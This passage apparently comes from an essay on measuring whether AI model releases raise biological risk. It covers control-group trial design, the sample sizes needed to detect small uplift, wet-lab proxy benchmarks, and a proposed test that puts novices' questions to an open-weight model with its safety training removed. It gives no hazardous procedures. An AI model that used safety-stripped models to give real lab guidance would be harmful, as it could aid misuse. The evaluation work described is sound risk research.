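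To show that a release adds no risk beyond existing open models, a developer would need to give the control group the best open model already available. Active Site's control group had no language models. The difference between two similar models is likely to be small, so a trial comparing them would need many participants. By the standards Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would take about 1,500 people in each group.

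Developers will therefore keep relying on proxy tests, and some of these are moving closer to ordinary laboratory work. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of routine experiments. Evaluators could also build an inexpensive test from the transcripts of Active Site's trial, by putting the novices' own badly worded questions to an open-weight model whose safety training has been removed and checking whether its advice would have had them start with the right materials.
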